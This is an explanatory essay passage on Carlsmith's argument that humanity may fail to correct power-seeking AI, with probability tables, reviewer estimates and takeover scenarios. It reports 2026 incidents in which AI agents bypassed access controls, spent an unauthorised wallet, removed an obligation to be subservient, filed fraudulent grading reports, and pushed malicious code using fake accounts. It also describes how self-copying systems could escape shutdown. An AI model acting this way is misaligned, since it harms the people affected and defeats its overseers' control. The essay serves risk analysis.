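More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, even if alignment has not improved, because they are better at working out what people want to see and which bids for power would fail. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that developers have fixed the problem or that their systems have become more careful. People might even conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence, which would encourage them to build more intelligent systems.

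Carlsmith thinks AI systems might misbehave openly for only a very short time. To see why power is useful, a system has to understand how people would react to what it does, and it can use much the same understanding to predict what would happen if they caught it. So a system that starts to see why power is useful may soon foresee the consequences of being caught, even if AI in general is improving slowly.

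Some developers may also carry on despite knowing the danger. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith finds it plausible that all reasonably cautious developers will one day know that certain systems are prone to seizing power, and that people will use those systems anyway. Cautious developers will then be at a disadvantage if the safer methods cost more or produce weaker systems.

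Carlsmith's main example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and senior politicians began paying attention in the late 1960s. A consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He admits that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to blame on someone. Those differences should help people respond if an AI system attacks a power grid, because everyone would notice and most people would want it stopped. They help less if AI systems gain influence through thousands of ordinary transactions, a kind of loss his argument is meant to include.

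The disempowerment premise assumes that the trillion-dollar damage has already happened, so earlier warnings must not have been enough to prevent it, which is a bad sign about the people in charge. But the damage would also be a much stronger warning than any before it, and governments that had ignored small incidents might not ignore this one. Carlsmith thinks that to stop the failures from recurring, people would probably have to change at least one basic cause: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use the systems, or the number of people able to take the risk.

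### What would make the loss permanent

People have often won power back from conquerors and dictators. Human rulers grow old, and they need soldiers and workers who may refuse to obey. AI systems do not age, and in a highly automated economy they might need very little human labour. If they took power from humanity, they could therefore hold it much longer than any human regime.

Backup copies would make a failure harder to reverse. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many copies that people could destroy them all only through an extreme "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Suppose there were 10,000 copies and people destroyed 99% of them. If the remaining 100 doubled in number every week, they would be back to 10,000 in less than seven weeks. The copies would need suitable machines and electricity to run, which would slow their spread and give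 investigators something to look for. But a few inactive copies could be stored on ordinary disks until someone ran them.

People could still carry out a reset in principle, but they might not accept the harm it would do. That harm grows as hospitals, banks and farms come to depend on computers, and it would grow further if AI systems ran most of them. If a government put off the decision for ten years, a reset might by then be deadlier than the system it was meant to remove. Carlsmith also considers a system that controls weapons so powerful that continuing to fight it would be extremely destructive. In both cases, people might choose to leave the system in place.

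They might then share power with it, either by agreeing on a compromise or by confining the system to a limited area and keeping control of everything else. Carlsmith doesn't examine these arrangements in depth. He thinks the situation would already be dire, and his doubts about whether an arrangement would last apply mainly to systems with long-term goals, which would have good reasons to go on gaining power. A system that wanted only to finish this week's work would have little reason to break the agreement.

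Human rivals have kept agreements for decades when each side could badly hurt the other. An agreement with AI systems might last for the same reason, as long as people remained strong enough to punish a breach. If the AI systems were improving faster than human defences, people would have less to bargain with every year. Sharing power might then be useful as a delay, but only if people used the time to learn how to align AI systems or build defences that could keep up.

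### The narrow band

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Leopold Aschenbrenner described one way correction could succeed. A rogue AI system seriously frightens the world, but people manage to shut it down. Governments then halt work on such systems, and researchers use safer, narrower AI to solve alignment.

Carlsmith agreed that using weaker systems to help align stronger ones is one of the main ways things could go well. But he thought a worldwide halt was a lot to ask for. He suspected that only systems in a "narrow band" of capability could provoke one, because they would have to be dangerous enough to make governments stop a broad and profitable industry, yet too weak to disempower people.

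Soares makes a similar argument. He thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage, or even ten trillion, without being able to kill everyone. Because he expects abilities to arrive in jumps, he thinks developers might pass through the range between those two levels of ability "in a weekend". Even a very sensible world would then get no warning from a trillion-dollar disaster.

Carlsmith answered with an example in which an AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills 50 million people. Humanity regains control by turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could easily imagine this leading to research bans, close international cooperation and threats to bomb any country that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares conceded that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't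 expect one, because too few systems would be capable of that much harm but no more.

The number of warnings depends on how long AI systems stay in the band. Suppose, with invented numbers, that while the best systems are in it, they cause a world-shaking failure once every two years on average. If these failures occur independently, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − e^(−T/2)

The chance is over 99% if developers take ten years to pass through the band, but about 22% if they take six months. So even a fairly wide band of ability could produce no warning if progress were fast enough. Warnings would be rarer still if a system could judge its own chances, because it might wait rather than make an attempt that would fail.

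The band may also be wider than Soares thinks, because doing damage and taking control require different abilities. Covid-19 cost far more than a trillion dollars without any intelligence, and a program that wrecked the world's payment systems might be unable to run a power station. This difference matters less to Soares, who thinks a system could kill everyone without first learning to govern them, but even killing everyone is much harder than causing a recession. AI systems might also overestimate their chances of taking control, as people who plan coups often do.

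The narrow-band argument also fits poorly with Carlsmith's premises, which concern total damage and total loss of power. Thousands of thefts, frauds and sabotaged networks could add up to a trillion dollars in damage even if no system involved came close to taking over. AI systems could keep causing such damage for many years, so the narrow band gives little reason to expect a sudden jump from these losses to human defeat. People would also have no single disaster to unite them in response. The narrow-band argument is therefore most useful for sudden takeovers, while Carlsmith's case for a gradual loss of power depends more on the comparison with climate change.

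### Are societies too cautious already?

Aschenbrenner expected people to stop dangerous AI systems because he thought societies were far too cautious about new technology. He told Open Philanthropy that authorities had suspended Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He thought such trials could have made vaccines available at least six months earlier and given the first country to run them a huge advantage. His view implies that anyone who expects competition to make countries reckless with AI should explain why it didn't do so with vaccines.

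Carlsmith accepted that this caution was worth remembering, but mentioned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Soares put more weight on the same example. He called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot and predicted that the world would neither end this research nor build the means to develop and deliver vaccines quickly. He argued that if governments can't stop a handful of academics from doing research with dubious benefits, they won't restrain an industry with enormous sums at stake. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had caused a strong reaction against nuclear power even though they were much smaller disasters.

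Aschenbrenner and Soares could both be right about Covid. A regulator had to approve each vaccine, and officials knew the public would blame them for any visible side effects. Gain-of-function research was much less visible, and stopping it would have required someone to act. The same fear of blame should encourage caution about AI if developers need permission to release a system, but Soares's example is the better guide if they can release it unless somebody intervenes. Even a strict regulator might approve a dangerous system that behaved well until after its release.

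Carlsmith observed that some apparent incompetence could be helpful, such as an excessive public reaction to a minor self-driving car accident. He was also less pessimistic than Soares about the developers. Soares imagined a company finding that its AI system was drawing up plans to kill all humans, and retraining it until the plans no longer appeared. Carlsmith thought such an explicit plan would alarm a company's leaders much more, but he was less sure how they would respond to less blatant misbehaviour.

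### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 developers had to deal with many cases of the less blatant kind. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the agent's written reasoning.

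Another case resembles Carlsmith's example of an easy correction, in which a laboratory notices a wallet and shuts the system down. During a test, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task, reasoning that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the funds. The model made the payment on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

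OpenAI set up a public page for such cases after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a new disclosure framework followed, and that its first six reports included one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation.

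It improved its grading too, which may matter more for the models' objectives. An automated grader had marked some of the answers in the hospital-data case as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the behaviour and makes it more likely to happen again. Carlsmith has a similar worry about penalising only the lies that people detect. In October one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

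The Australian government reacted most strongly. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards.

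Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans, announced in November, for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct implications were minor.

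Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI systems internet access and switched off some of their safeguards while testing their hacking abilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI (2026) found that, in the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

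Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). None of these actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI published a report within about a week and then improved its containment and monitoring. Its hacking tests no longer include internet access by default.

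The investigation that followed gives some reason to doubt that closer monitoring of AI systems will be enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent. The investigators warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, because a reader might mistake a failure of alignment for an honest misunderstanding.

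These incidents did far less damage than the high-impact failure premise requires. A thousand incidents costing a million dollars each would reach only a thousandth of its trillion-dollar threshold, and AISI knows of no harm from its own case. Some of the incidents happened in tests, but that doesn't rule them out, since Carlsmith counts a system that escapes its training environment as unintentionally deployed. However, the agents in the hospital-data, wallet and AISI cases seem to have broken rules to complete their tasks, and the published accounts don't describe them trying to keep power afterwards. At most, these incidents were warning shots. Gaining access without permission is on Carlsmith's list of worrying signs, and an agent that does so to finish a task is already treating power as useful.

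The year's incidents are mixed evidence on whether people would correct failures in time. Companies changed their practices and Australia's government planned new laws after failures much smaller than the trillion-dollar one that Soares expected to make hardly any difference. But Australia has yet to put most of those plans into effect, and one country's rules may do little to restrain developers elsewhere. Detection was often slow, and many of the changes restrict what AI systems can access without addressing why they break rules when they can. The narrow-band argument remains untested, because no incident frightened governments enough to consider a worldwide halt.

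## The probability given to disempowerment and its revisions

Carlsmith gave the disempowerment premise, that people will fail at correction on the largest scale, a 40% probability, assuming that the first four premises hold. It was one of six probabilities in the draft he made public with *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on 28 April 2021, years before the incidents just described.

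| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that the argument gets this far | Probability that it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Alignment much harder than attractive misalignment | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
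| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The third column shows the running product of the probabilities: 65% × 80% is 52%, 40% of that is 20.8%, and so on. Carlsmith rounded the final 5.1% to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by power-seeking systems that don't meet the APS definition.

The last column shows that he expected one of the argument's early premises to fail, probably because nobody would be able to build APS systems by 2070 or because aligning them would be less difficult than the argument requires. He gave only about 8% to a future in which AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage and humanity then recovers. But if the damage did happen, he thought recovery was more likely than disempowerment, by 60% to 40%.

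He explained the other figures briefly. He based the 65% for premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress, which he didn't defend in the report. His main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without forming an APS system. On premise 3, he thought it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot. He also expected liability, regulation and fear for their own safety to put developers off systems they weren't sure of. On premise 4, he expected people to respond to early warnings and to try hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He admitted he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

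### Why 40%

Carlsmith's 40% reflects two opposing considerations. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of all human power, and he didn't think the damage would inevitably grow that far, especially if AI improved slowly. But a world with that much damage would already look "dire" to him, because people would have deployed dangerous systems despite the warnings. They might then bring the problem under control, though he thought this "far from certain".

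Carlsmith's other damage figures make the trillion-dollar threshold look lower. It is about 1.3 times the cost of Chernobyl, which he puts at about $770 billion, and a sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost the United States. The damage can also add up over any period before 2070, so AI systems that did $50 billion of harm a year would reach the threshold in twenty years. Because Carlsmith fixed the threshold in 2021 dollars, it shrinks relative to a growing economy. At 3% annual growth, the world economy would be more than four times as large in 2070 as in 2021.

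A world that had only just crossed the threshold might therefore be in much less trouble than "dire" suggests. But premise 4 also covers futures in which AI systems do a hundred times as much damage, and the 40% has to be an average across all these cases.

Carlsmith could have chosen a damage threshold other than $1 trillion without changing the overall probability of disempowerment. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the futures with more than $1 trillion in damage also exceed $16 trillion, and that humanity loses control only in that half. With a $16 trillion threshold, the probability of reaching it would be 6.8% instead of 13.5%, and the probability of disempowerment after that would be 80% instead of 40%. Their product would still be 5.4%. Because the 40% depends on the threshold, anyone who quotes it should also mention the $1 trillion.

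The 40% also averages over different speeds of progress. Carlsmith doesn't give separate figures for fast and slow take-offs, but an invented example shows how they could combine. Suppose that a third of the futures with trillion-dollar damage have a fast take-off, and that humanity loses control in 70% of those and in 25% of the rest. The average is

(1/3 × 70%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 40%

A reader who accepts these numbers but rules out a fast take-off would have to lower the probability of the disempowerment premise to 25%. With the other 2021 figures unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would be about 3.2%.

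### How firm the numbers were

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He didn't think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The estimates don't have to be extreme to produce a range this wide. Six probabilities of 46% multiply to about 1%, and six of 86% to about 40%. His own estimates give the same total as six probabilities of 61%.

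He also tried drawing each probability at random from a range, which narrowed the spread of totals somewhat. But he noted that this missed some correlations. For example, someone who thinks alignment is easy will probably also expect people to recover from failures, so their low estimates will tend to occur together. Independent draws would make that combination look rarer than it is.

Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He saw this as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, though he added that the variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying.

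He had two broader doubts. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also talked about AI risk mostly with his friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about it than most people. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures but found it difficult.

With the other five figures fixed, a probability of 20% for the disempowerment premise gives a total of 2.6%, and 60% gives 7.7%. Even a probability of 100% would give only 12.8%, because Carlsmith thought the first four premises would probably not all hold.

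### The version with three premises

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises to see whether his estimate depended on how he had divided the argument up. He kept premise 1 at 65%. He gave 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and 20% to misaligned systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.55%, which he again rounded to 5%.

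The longer version implies slightly different numbers. Its second and third premises multiply to 32%, and its last three to about 25%. Carlsmith explained part of the difference by noting that the 35% also covers futures without strong incentives to build APS systems, where he thought a misaligned system was less likely to look worth deploying. If alignment were much harder in 15% of those futures, the total would be 35%.

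The 20% is harder to reconcile. Of 100 futures in which APS systems are feasible, 32 have both strong incentives and hard alignment in the longer version, and about 7.9 of those end in catastrophe. In the shorter version, 35 have hard alignment, and 20% of those, or seven, end in catastrophe. But the 35 include the 32, so they should contain at least 7.9 catastrophes, and the 20% should have been at least 23%.

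This mismatch is tiny compared with a range of 1% to 40%, and it may just reflect a preference for round numbers, but it means the two versions match only roughly. They are also weak evidence for each other, since Carlsmith wrote both and tried to make them consistent.

He also reversed the wording of both versions, so that each premise described things going well. He gave the reversed disempowerment premise, that power-seeking would not grow into the loss of nearly all human power, a 60% chance. Both reversed versions gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He found the exercise somewhat helpful, but conceded that he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

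### The revision of May 2022

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not include new probabilities for the premises. The version posted that June still contains the six probabilities from 2021, and multiplying them gives at most half his revised estimate.

The new total is not enough to work out the probability he then gave the disempowerment premise. To reach 10% by changing that premise alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%. But smaller changes to several premises would also have been enough. For example, 50% for premise 3, 75% for premise 4 and 55% for premise 5 give a total of 10.2%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one premise after the first, because even certainty that APS systems would arrive raises the total to only 7.9%.

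Carlsmith explained the revision a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Soon after releasing the report, he realised that 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance to the arrival of APS systems, so a 5% risk of catastrophe meant he would be about 92% confident of survival if they arrived. He didn't expect to feel that calm when facing "a machine that outstrips human intelligence in science, strategy, persuasion, power", let alone billions of them.

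Carlsmith thinks he had made a common mistake, which is to judge a distant danger by how real it feels now. He illustrates it with a future model, GPT-6. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it was and at 10% if it wasn't. The overall risk should be

(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

Before GPT-6 exists, though, the same person might guess only 20% for the first case, for a total of 18%. If GPT-6 then turned out to be as clever as expected, the estimate would jump to 50%, even though nothing surprising had happened.

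Growing more worried isn't always a sign of this mistake. Carlsmith, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If they reach the place where a sign would have told them there was no waterfall, and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. On his 2021 figures, the arrival of APS systems should likewise have raised the total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

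If people reason consistently, the average of the probabilities they might hold later must equal the one they hold now. Someone at 5% can therefore assign at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 10%, since a higher chance would push the average above 5%. So a doubling doesn't prove that Carlsmith had been inconsistent. He thinks he was, because his 5% implied that he would probably become less worried as the evidence came in, and he doubts he would have predicted that if asked.

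The strongest objection to his explanation is that fear can be a poor guide. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash in advance just because they know it will seem much more likely once the plane is in the air. He replies that his future self will know much more about AI than he does now, and that he would also defer to that self if it turned out to be less afraid. This is reasonable, but it makes the higher figure depend on a prediction about his own reactions, so readers who don't share those reactions have little reason to accept it.

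The machine he imagines is also more capable than an APS system has to be, because it surpasses people in every field he names. If the 65% refers to the weaker kind of system and the fear to the stronger kind, he has changed the required level of capability partway through the calculation. He may have been forecasting the stronger systems all along, but then the 65% applies to a narrower premise than the one he wrote.

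By the time Carlsmith wrote the essay, GPT-4 and the strange and threatening behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had also alarmed him. Both appeared in 2023, so neither can explain his May 2022 revision.

### The shorter report and later statements

In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith quoted the conclusion of the version for Oxford University Press, which again gave a probability of more than 10%. The 2022 figure was for existential catastrophe by 2070, while this one was for the chance that he would "live to see" AI systems permanently disempower humanity. The change from catastrophe to disempowerment matters little, since in 2021 he had thought that such disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. The new time limit may not matter much either, because he had chosen 2070 as a date he could expect to reach.

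The conclusion also describes the steps in words instead of numbers. He thinks it "more likely than not" that people will become able to build "powerful AI agents" in his lifetime. He calls it quite plausible that alignment will be difficult, plausible that people will deploy such systems anyway with catastrophic results, and plausible that efforts to contain the problem will then fail. This last step is the disempowerment premise, stated as a failure to correct the problem. "Plausible" is as consistent with 25% or 60% as with his old 40%.

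His most recent estimate is even vaguer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline or probabilities for separate steps, and he didn't limit the claim to misaligned power-seeking. Double digits start at 10%, so his estimate may not have changed since 2022.

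He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and he said that going through it in detail had made him more pessimistic. In brief, the plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that alignment didn't need major scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make those advances quickly, under commercial and political pressure, while finding it harder and harder to check the systems' work. Some of those systems might be working against them. His reasons concern superintelligence and don't show how he would now judge the weaker systems in the 2021 argument.

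### Other ways of dividing the argument

Some later writers have kept the outline of Carlsmith's argument but dropped the probabilities. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar lists her own simplified claims alongside his premises. Her systems can do "many important tasks at or above human level". This requires more tasks than Carlsmith's "some set of tasks" but a lower level of performance, since his systems must beat the best humans. She replaces 2070 with "the not-too-distant future" and includes no equivalent of his premise about incentives.

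She also drops the trillion-dollar damage threshold. Her version of Carlsmith's premise 4 is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, which would be true even if they were caught at once and did no harm. Her next claim, that this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, therefore has to cover every step from a first failed attempt to total defeat. A forecaster should give this claim a lower probability than Carlsmith's 40%, because it doesn't assume that AI systems have already done enormous damage.

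Hadshar states this claim but leaves it outside her review, which concentrates on misalignment and power-seeking. Her first condition also partly assumes the claim, since it requires some AI systems to be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". Carlsmith defined his capability threshold without reference to danger, so that readers would have to judge separately whether such systems could disempower humans.

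The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* and call it the Problem of Power-Seeking. They summarise it as the claim that advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. That is closer to Carlsmith's premise 4 than to his premise 5, since dangerous behaviour can still fail to disempower humans.

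*Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the argument claim by claim. One claim is that AI systems with long-term goals may seek power and "aim to disempower humanity". The next is that they could succeed and cause an existential catastrophe, which combines Carlsmith's last two premises. The first claim is narrower than his, because he allows humanity to lose its power to systems that never had that aim. The second is easier to accept, because it requires only that they "could" succeed, whereas Carlsmith's 40% is the probability that they actually will.

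Carlsmith has moved towards a narrower account. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a system counts as taking part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to help cause one. He says readers can substitute other forms of power-seeking, but the basic case is now a deliberate bid for control with a realistic chance of success.

His 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* replaces the 2021 premises with three sets of conditions, again without probabilities. Carlsmith is mainly interested there in superintelligent systems, though he also discusses weaker ones:

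- **Agency:** the system makes plans that include ways of seizing power, its plans really do drive its behaviour, and it sticks to them long enough to carry them out.
- **Motivation:** it cares about the results of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** all things considered, seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative.

He expects developers to build systems that meet roughly the first two conditions by default, because useful long-term assistants need most of the same properties. He is much less sure about incentives, even for superintelligent systems.

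His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success, and would have to leave the country afterwards. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. A simple formula for it is

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*

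Here *p* is her chance of success, *A* the value of the money to her, *I* her dislike of what she would have to do to get it, *F* the cost of failure and *N* the value of staying honest. Suppose that *A* is 100, *I* is 20, *F* is 60 and *N* is 15. At even odds, theft is worth 10 to her, less than the 15 from staying honest, so she keeps her job. At a 90% chance of success, theft is worth 66, so she steals the money even though her character is the same.

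The formula suggests why it is so hard to assign a probability to the disempowerment premise. An AI system that falls well short of superintelligence will often have a low *p*, and may behave well for that reason alone. But *p* also depends on how well people can still detect and punish a power grab, a factor shared by all systems. A trillion dollars of damage could lead governments to build better defences, which would lower *p* and give many systems less reason to attempt a power grab, or it could destroy existing defences and have the opposite effect.

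## What reviewers and superforecasters made of the disempowerment premise

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own figures, and he published twelve of the reviews, with some replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The typical reviewer was slightly more pessimistic about the disempowerment premise than Carlsmith, who gave it 40%, while the superforecasters were far more optimistic.

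### The reviewers and their questions

Four of the reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Most of the others worked on AI or forecasting, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist who works on AI wrote a review but declined to publish it.

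Open Philanthropy picked these people, so their numbers are poor evidence of what experts in general believe. The numbers also come from different times. Aschenbrenner gave his views as of July 2021, whereas Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, after GPT-4 came out.

In its form for reviewers, Open Philanthropy summarised what Carlsmith had written about each premise, asked whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and then asked for a rough probability that the premise was true, given all the earlier ones. A footnote explained these probabilities in terms of bets. For example, if you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if Kanye West becomes the next president, you think his chance is below 10%.

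Reviewers read Carlsmith's report before they answered, so they knew his numbers. Aschenbrenner kept Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4 and changed the other three. A reviewer's figure that is close to Carlsmith's may therefore reflect his influence as much as the reviewer's own thinking.

### The numbers

The table's "overall estimate" is each reviewer's own probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. The last two columns are calculations that show how much the disempowerment premise matters.

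| Reviewer | Disempowerment premise | Overall estimate | Total with Carlsmith's other five figures | Total with the reviewer's other figures and 40% for disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous computer scientist | far below 1% | below 0.001% | below 0.13% | – |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
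| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 12% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Nanda | 64% | 9% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Wallace | 75% | 2% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Lifland | 80% | 30% | 10.3% | 15% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 65% | 12.2% | 18% |
| Soares | no separate figure | over 77% | – | – |

Soares gave a single probability of 95% for roughly the last three premises. Wallace gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, so his totals leave it out. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is higher than the 44% he would get by multiplying his six premise probabilities, because he distrusts that method.

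The eleven reviewers' median estimate for disempowerment is 50%, and seven of them gave estimates above Carlsmith's 40%. But three of those seven, Tarsney, Wallace and the anonymous engineer, gave a lower overall risk than he did, because they thought the earlier premises were probably not all true.

Carlsmith's other five figures multiply to 12.84%, so replacing only his 40% gives

total = 12.84% × the reviewer's figure for disempowerment

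The result ranges from about 0.06% with Thorstad's figure to about 12% with Kokotajlo's. Without the two reviewers with the lowest results, the range is 2.6% to 12%, a less than fivefold difference. The same nine reviewers' overall estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

The last column does the reverse, setting every reviewer's figure for disempowerment to 40% and keeping their other figures. The totals still range from 0.5% to 18%, again excluding the two lowest. These reviewers therefore disagreed mostly about whether APS systems would arrive, how hard they would be to align and whether they would do serious damage.

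Garfinkel gave 30% for disempowerment, not far below Carlsmith, but only 15% for aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he wrote that some failures are much less natural for a technology than others. Someone could make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, he wrote, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce an exploding pair by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that doesn't kill everyone is more like trousers that don't explode or a plane that doesn't crash. Carlsmith liked the example and said that if power-seeking turned out not to be a natural failure for APS systems, things would be "really looking up".

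Some of the low totals depend heavily on forecasts that AI would progress slowly. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. After the progress in mathematics, programming and hacking by 2026, those figures look too low. If each reviewer raised that estimate to Carlsmith's 65% and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 11%, Aschenbrenner's to 1.4% and Garfinkel's to 0.9%. Wallace would then be more worried than Carlsmith was in 2021, because Wallace thought damage and disempowerment were likely if people deployed misaligned systems.

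### Reasons for high figures

Carlsmith summarised each reviewer's main objections in a public spreadsheet. By his summary, Kokotajlo thought that much of people's optimism depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond. If the warnings never come or people fail to use them, the world will have learned little by the time the trillion-dollar damage occurs, and a 95% probability of disempowerment follows fairly easily.

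Kokotajlo also expected APS systems much sooner than Carlsmith did. In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave them a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, against Carlsmith's 20%. Kokotajlo thought the gap made little practical difference. Carlsmith thought it mattered, especially if the risk is much higher when the systems come early. An early arrival would leave less time to fix misalignment and build defences, so a forecaster's estimate for the first premise should influence their estimate for the fifth.

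Lifland's 80% reflects his concern about how many people might build these systems. He thought Carlsmith's breakdown of the argument leads readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should also ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. Stopping one dangerous system helps little if another company can build the next one a year later. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that he could have stressed it more.

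Nanda gave the premise 64% and wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots as a separate variable. He also thought the discussion of deployment assumed that people weigh costs and benefits more rationally than they do, and paid too little attention to bias. A developer who has spent ten years on a system may fail to see the evidence that it is dangerous. This objection is mainly about deployment, but it also applies to correction, since the same people may have to decide whether to switch the system off.

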